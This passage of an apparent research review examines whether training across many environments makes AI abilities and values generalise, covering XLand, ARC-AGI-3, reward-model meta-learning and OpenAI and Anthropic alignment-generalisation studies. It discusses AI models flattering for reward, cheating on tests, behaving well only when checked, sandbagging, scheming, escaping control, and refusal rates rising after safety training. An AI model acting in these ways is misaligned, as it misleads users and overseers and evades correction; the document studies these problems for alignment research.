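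The agent sees the world from its own viewpoint and receives a description of its goal. It trained on 700,000 games, and the training program kept adjusting the selection to match what the agent could currently learn from. Training on a fixed selection did not work well enough. The experimenters kept some games out of training, including Capture the Flag, hide and seek, and tag. They report that the agent played these well and earned at least some reward on every test level that a person could solve.

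That second result is measured against a low standard. A game lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns reward at every step on which its goal is met, so meeting the goal on a single step is enough to count. Stooke and colleagues also found that about 30 minutes of further training on a new game could drastically improve the agent's score, so on some held-out games it had been playing far below the level it could reach.

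They describe games such as hide and seek as far outside the training distribution. The combinations may well have been unusual, but the agent had trained on the same relations, objects and controls, and with goals that varied from game to game. In this report's terms, such games are new domains of a familiar kind.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), also varied the rules of the world. In its version of XLand, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. The rules, goals and landscapes can combine into more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

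The team trained its agent, AdA, by meta-learning. In each episode, AdA gets between one and six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every attempt but AdA's memory does not, so it can use what it discovered earlier. Its weights stay fixed during the episode, and reinforcement learning adjusts them between episodes to make AdA better at learning within one. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the team either discarded tasks that failed a comparison between AdA and a player that does nothing, or favoured tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve.

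AdA adapted to held-out, hand-written tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. An ordinary recurrent network could not do this, but a transformer could, and results improved with larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks. AdA's success is stronger evidence than XLand's that an agent can learn how to learn, because some rules were hidden and AdA had to discover them. But every rule in training and testing had the same form, so the results don't show how AdA would do with rules of a different form.

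### Language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models that act as agents, for example by searching for information or operating software. In these experiments, an environment is a program that sets tasks, responds to the model's actions and checks the result.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that these agents also need more domains, not just more examples, because adding tasks inside a single environment does not generally train an agent to adapt to other environments.

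The best evidence that training on more environments improves performance on unseen ones comes from *RLVE* (2025), which describes training four models on collections of environments of different sizes and testing them on 50 held-out environments. All four did better when trained on more environments. Each environment could generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data in the smaller collections can't explain the difference.

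*Agent-World* (2026) tested the largest range, from 0 to 1,978 training environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and it rose most between 10 and 500 environments. Web search improved most, from 7.0% to 47.0%, which seems to account for about half of the average gain. Part of the total gain must also come from training on tool use at all, since the starting model was trained on no environments.

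*EnvFactory* (2026) reports improvement as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85, and describes the returns as diminishing. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain anyway. The larger sets presumably also contained more tasks.

A model can improve on benchmarks and still handle unfamiliar environments poorly. In *EnvScaler* (2026), supervised training on synthetic environments raised scores on three benchmarks by 4 to 12 points, averaged over three models. In the reinforcement learning that followed, small models were more easily misled by unreliable rewards and learned strategies that carried over poorly to unseen environments.

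Pretraining could also have supplied some of the answers in such tests. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) ruled this out for facts by training agents to search for information about a fictional world, then testing them in two new worlds that shared no facts with their training data. One was the same size as the training world and the other was ten times larger. Scores in both followed the same pattern as in the training world, and the Qwen2.5 models still searched more for harder questions. The agents had therefore learned how to search rather than what the answers were. Even the larger world was still a new domain of a familiar kind, because the agents could search it in the same way.

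### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test that aims for more novelty. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. Each game combines several mechanisms, and the designers tried to make it unlike existing video games and the other games in the set. They judged two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

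There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The Foundation deliberately gave the private games mostly different mechanisms, because the public and private sets of its earlier puzzles had been too alike. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The model would then hardly need to adapt to the private set. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

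A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets $(10/100)^2$, or 1%, for that level. People can solve all the games. When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on 55 of the private games with the Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a game, and this one lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, raised the score to 99.9%. With that harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions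 than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra can therefore succeed in games that were kept from it, though there is a small risk that some of the private games leaked through earlier tests. OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to identify which part of the training made this possible. Astra may have trained on many different environments, on games resembling the public ones, or on neither. The score also depends partly on how people run the model. With the Standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings, and changing the harness added more than 30 points without further training.

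To find out whether the number of training environments mattered, OpenAI would have to train copies of the model on different numbers of environments and keep everything else the same, as Cobbe and colleagues did with CoinRun. The missing information also makes it hard to judge how new the games were to the model. If it had trained on thousands of small games with unstated rules, another such game would be new but of a familiar kind, even if its designers had tried to make it original.

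## Whether values and preferences can be trained to generalise this way

Bergman proposed his scheme for alignment, but all his examples concern ability. Developers can't rehearse the situations that matter most, such as when an AI system could copy itself out of their control, so the system's honesty and openness to correction have to carry over from ordinary situations.

Some goals also stop being well defined in unfamiliar situations. *Value generalisation theory of change* gives the example of preventing human suffering. People know what this means in ordinary cases, but nobody has defined "human" or "suffering" for every possible future. If engineers learned to simulate brains, it would be unclear whether the goal covered the simulations. The essay calls it *model splintering* when a system's picture of the world changes so much that its old goals no longer fit. The system then has to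 extend its goals, and people would want it to do so roughly as they would.

### Whether values generalise less well than abilities

Some alignment researchers expect abilities to carry over to new situations more readily than values do. Soares gave an early statement of this view in *A central AI alignment problem*.

One argument that values are harder to train this way than beliefs is that acting on a mistaken aim doesn't cause the kind of failure that exposes a mistaken belief. Suppose a model has learned a wrong formula for the strength of a beam. If it uses the formula to design a bridge, the bridge fails in simulation, and a model trying to design a working bridge will look for the error. Now suppose a model has learned to flatter people because flattery earned it good ratings. When it flatters someone in a new situation, no failure prompts it to look for an error. It may notice that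 it has this aim, but whether it tries to get rid of the aim depends on what other aims it has.

A related argument is that training good values requires better-designed tasks than training capabilities does. Almost any demanding task, even a badly designed one, makes a model more capable, because finding a way to cheat also takes skill. But if the reward sometimes favours flattery over honesty, a model that is always honest scores lower than one that flatters when flattery is rewarded, so training selects for the model that flatters.

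*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite, mainly on the grounds that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss values constantly. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually assume it is bad, but caution alone won't help it do a difficult task.

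These are good reasons to expect a capable system to know what people value, but weaker reasons to expect it to act accordingly, since it could predict human judgements perfectly and still pursue something else. The essay concedes that it is unclear how training instils values in such systems. Its argument is strongest for designs in which a separate judge controls what the system learns to do. Even then, the essay notes that a system trained to satisfy the judge may find the judge's weak points.

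Another reply is that values can generalise well enough without resembling human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs with such values to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough even though they misclassify some slightly altered pictures that would not fool a person. According to the essay, more powerful systems could plausibly behave as well as current ones, or better, even if their motives are strange. But while a classifier doesn't choose its own pictures, a system that searches for the action it rates most highly is more likely to find the cases where its values are wrong.

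### A reward model that practises on several domains

Developers often train language models on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Then the language model, called the *policy* at this stage, learns to write responses that score well. The optimistic argument relies on a separate judge like the reward model, so the reward model's performance on new domains partly tests that argument.

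Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trained a reward model by meta-learning. Each round has four steps.

1. Pick a training domain at random and take a policy that has already trained on example texts from it.
2. Train the policy further on those texts, giving more weight to texts that the reward model scores highly. This is the inner step, and it consists of between 50 and 200 updates.
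3. Take two responses from the same domain that people have compared, and measure how strongly the policy now favours the preferred one.
4. Adjust the reward model with the gradient of that result, traced back through the policy's training.

Let $r_\phi(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives it. The inner loss for one text is

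$$-\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and the outer loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_{\theta}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y^- \mid x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how much the rewards matter. With $\beta = 1$, a text with a reward of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a text with a reward of 0, and with $\beta = 8$ it gets 1.3 times the weight.

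The outer loss thus depends on what the policy learns from the reward model. But both steps use the same domain, as in MetaICL, so the reward model is trained to teach the policy within each domain but not to transfer between domains.

Jia tested the method on 22 held-out domains: four categories of Amazon reviews and 18 subjects of Reddit questions. For each new domain, Jia trained the policy on example texts from that domain, weighted by the finished reward model. The method therefore needs example texts from the new domain but no human comparisons.

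For the Reddit questions, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with answers people had preferred. The table shows the policy's win rate averaged over the 18 subjects. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here with a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons from all training domains. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

| Method | Win rate |
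|---|---|
| Example texts only | 55.1% |
| DPO | 56.6% |
| PPO, policy trained on the training domains | 56.8% |
| PPO, policy trained on the new domain | 60.3% |
| Jia's method | 66.9% |

Jia's method had the highest win rate in all 18 subjects, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But its 6.6-point lead over the best PPO version may not come from meta-learning, because the two methods also train the policy differently. A better control would weight the example texts in the same way as Jia's method but use the pooled reward model. Jia also chose between reward models by their accuracy on "evaluation sets". Elsewhere in the paper, that term refers to data from the test domains, so those domains may have influenced the choice.

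A reward model was trained on questions about 15 subjects and tested on questions about three others. All the questions came from the same website and had the same kind of human votes, so the test domains were new but similar to the training domains. The experiment doesn't test whether preferences carry over to decisions with different stakes.

### Keeping up with a policy that changes

Training the policy causes another distribution shift. A reward model is trained on responses from an early policy, but reinforcement learning then changes what the policy writes. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues found that the reward model then scores both responses in most pairs nearly the same, so it provides little guidance.

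Their method, MetaRM, starts from a measure of how well the reward model separates responses. For $k$ responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to the same prompt $x$, it is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the reward model. Each update has four steps.

1. Take a batch of prompts, with five responses to each from the current policy.
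2. Make a trial copy of the reward model and move its weights a small step in the direction that increases $J$.
3. Measure the copy's loss, $L$, on the original human comparisons.
4. Discard the copy and update the original weights with the gradient of $L$ at the copy's weights.

If $\eta$ is the size of the trial step, the loss of the copy is approximately

$$L(\theta) + \eta\, L'(\theta)\cdot J'(\theta).$$

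This is low when the change that separates the new responses also improves the fit to the old comparisons. MLDG's objective has a similar term, but there both gradients come from labelled data. In MetaRM the new responses are unlabelled, and $J$ increases with any difference between their scores, even when the worse response scores higher. If the reward model scores the worse of two new responses slightly higher, the trial step widens the error. Only the old comparisons can prevent this, so the method relies on the old preferences still holding for the new responses.

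Dou and colleagues alternately updated a seven-billion-parameter policy and its reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those the same model gave before reinforcement learning, on 100 prompts per task. Ties were common in the first two tasks.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
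| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 72% |

Human evaluators gave similar results. The policy improved for three or four rounds without new human comparisons, which are expensive to collect. But these figures don't separate the effect of MetaRM from that of reinforcement learning itself. With 100 prompts, the declines after the best round are also small enough to be due to chance.

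Dou and colleagues report that MetaRM also outperformed other methods on prompts from datasets absent from the reward model's training. It used unlabelled responses to those prompts, so it was adapting to a known domain. MetaRM adapts a reward model to one shift at a time, after the shift has begun, and doesn't train the model to handle shifts in general.

### What reward models learn to prefer

A reward model can do well on new subjects and still have learned the wrong preference. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of datasets to find such cases. Each pair has a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. The reward model is given an instruction and two responses, and picks the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing scores 50%.

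In some of the pairs, called *extreme*, the source and target are very different. LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, did surprisingly well on many of these. After training on Python problems, it picked the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time.

Other pairs, called *probing*, are designed to expose a particular mistake. In one, the instruction forbids something but mentions that the responder would get $100 for doing it. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward model preferred the disobedient response. It also favoured correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. Models trained on the target data itself were right nearly every time on most datasets, so lack of ability doesn't explain these failures.

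Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the target examples but was right on only 66%, so its choices matched predictability more closely than instruction-following. In most training examples the better response is also the more predictable one, just as features 1 and 3 coincide in the three-feature problem. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the rule's accuracy on the source data hardly predicted how often the reward model would make the same mistakes as the rule on the target data.

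Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on extreme pairs, where results already looked good, but not, on average, on the probing pairs that revealed hidden failures.

The 15 hardest and most varied pairs form a benchmark called GENIES. Its score compares a method with the predictability rule:

$$\frac{S - Z}{T}.$$

Here $S$ is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, $Z$ is the accuracy of the rule, and $T$ is the accuracy the model can reach by training on the target. A method that closed the whole gap on every pair would average 48%. The table shows five of the seven methods tested.

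| Method | Accuracy when trained on the target | Score when trained on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | 85% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 94% | 4% |
| Examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |

The top two methods look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, without changing its weights. They fit familiar data less well than fine-tuning did but generalised better. Even Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 pairs, so the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions.

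Each method learned from one source at a time, so the results show the problem that training on many shifts would have to solve but don't test that solution. An engineer could test it by using 50 of the 69 pairs in an outer objective and holding out the rest, including whole types of mistake. It would be reasonable to start with small models, because accuracy across the pairs correlated strongly between LLaMA-30B and smaller models (0.95 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model).

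### Good conduct in fields outside training

Reward models only judge responses, but in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model's behaviour directly and measured how far it spread. They wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads as bad behaviour does in *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow form of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to deceive people or give harmful advice.

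A language model wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the data for reinforcement learning, and the rest was ordinary training data. A baseline model was trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone.

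The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three. A control run that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the gains depended on the reward and not just the topics.

A narrower experiment gives better evidence about transfer. Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the special 5% to conversations about health, and the model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The reward for good conduct had never applied to code, so in that respect this was a new kind of shift. But the model had plenty of other experience with code, and honesty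 about a medical claim may draw on the same tendency as honesty about a test result.

Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals. The model trained on all fields refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases where neither model refused, the model trained on all fields still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

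Good conduct also became harder to undo with a prompt. A prompt to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance.

Training a model on stories about good behaviour seems to have less effect than rewarding it for behaving well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with 230,000 invented stories about AI systems that face a choice between good and bad behaviour. One copy of a model trained on stories in which the AI behaves well, another on stories in which it behaves badly, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, but no safety training.

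The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories. In chat, the two copies that had read stories did about equally well on most evaluations and generally matched or beat the third. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The agent tests included some from Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The effect of the stories faded as the tests became less like them. In Jagadeesh's experiment, by contrast, training also improved scores on a test of scheming, though refusals on that test rose by 10 points.

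Both teams used pooled training. Neither rewarded a model for applying behaviour it learned in one field to another, so we don't know whether an outer objective for this would have helped.

### Training a model to predict how it will generalise

If developers can't reliably make a model's conduct carry over to new situations, they might at least be able to predict when it won't. Research fellows at Anthropic tried to train a model to make these predictions. They made 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice, each on one subject, such as careers or finance. They then took the following steps for a pair of subjects.

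1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad advice about one subject, say careers.
2. Ask the copy about the other subject, say how much to invest, and record its answer.
3. Give the original model a few examples of the careers advice in its prompt, followed by the same question about investing.
4. Train the original model to give the answer that the copy gave.

After training on enough of these pairs, the model should be able to read a sample of training data and behave as it would if it had been fine-tuned on that data. This has the structure of meta-learning, in that the model learns to reproduce the effect of a whole fine-tuning run. Without this practice, a model's response to examples in a prompt is a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning, because prompted examples often don't produce emergent misalignment even when fine-tuning on similar examples does.

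The fellows used 50 subjects for this training, which gives 2,500 ordered pairs, and tested on pairs where one or both subjects were new. They rated how harmful the predicted and actual answers were and measured the difference. A model with four billion parameters predicted better than all the baselines. A model with half a billion parameters did worse than a baseline that ignored the fine-tuning data and gave the typical answer for each subject. In the small model, almost all the variation in how harmful the answers were came from the question, so there was little for it to learn about the effect of training.

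The new subjects were still topics people ask for advice on, and the fellows describe them as coming from the same distribution as the training subjects. A person who had seen a few cases of emergent misalignment could also have guessed the pattern. A second experiment, on preferences such as a favourite dinner or a dream job, was also positive, but the links between preferences were again fairly predictable. The fellows wanted to test cases that would surprise a person, which are the ones where a developer would most need a prediction, but they couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

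### Situations that developers cannot rehearse

An outer objective needs someone to score the held-out cases. People can tell whether advice about a recipe is good, but they may be unable to tell whether an AI system's plan for a power grid is safe. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing training methods on easier shifts, where people can check the cases both before and after the shift, much as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels. A method that generalises good judgement from school to university mathematics is more likely to generalise beyond that. They acknowledge that a model can succeed on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so a method that works there may fail on tasks that no person can judge.

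Another problem is that a model that recognises tests can pass them all without behaving well elsewhere. Like the two goals in CoinRun, "be honest" and "be honest when someone is checking" earn the same reward in every scored episode, however many there are.

A model can act only on whether a situation looks like a test. If some scored episodes look exactly like ordinary use, a model that is honest only in apparent tests will lose reward on them. Real conversations are therefore useful for both training and evaluation. Sixteen of Jagadeesh's 53 evaluations used data from real users, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have recognised the artificial tests, which could explain part of that difference, though the two sets of evaluations also measured different things. Jagadeesh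 and colleagues do not rule out evaluation awareness as a partial cause of their results.

Some alignment researchers propose broadening the training set to cover the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control or how to use power. They would also vary the setting, length and details of each scenario, as in domain randomisation. Critics reply that invented scenarios about seizing power look artificial, so training on them may teach a model to recognise tests. One critic believed that Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that this had made the model more aware of evaluations. A supporter answered that the scenarios had perhaps been too few and too alike, but was unsure how much adding variety would help.

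It is also unclear what training should vary. An engineer working with rotated digits can list the angles used in training and check whether a new one lies between them, but nobody has a comparable list for conduct. A model may have separate internal representations of honesty in general and honesty when it matters, and training could strengthen only one of them. Training a model to state the right goals could also fail if the rest of its training rewards different ones, since a model that reasons well may notice the conflict.

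Even a very broad training set would leave out situations with real stakes. If a model can tell a simulated chance to escape from a real one, the real one is a new kind of distribution shift. Developers can try to make simulations indistinguishable from reality, but this becomes harder as models get better at checking details, and it is hardest for events that have never happened.

The more hopeful reply is that conduct may depend on a few general traits, so that a model can respond to a new kind of situation with a trait it already has. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such traits by comparing many OpenAI models' scores on a large set of alignment evaluations. One common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107. Some common tendency probably affects scores across evaluations,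 but a model's good score on one is still weak evidence that it will score well on another.
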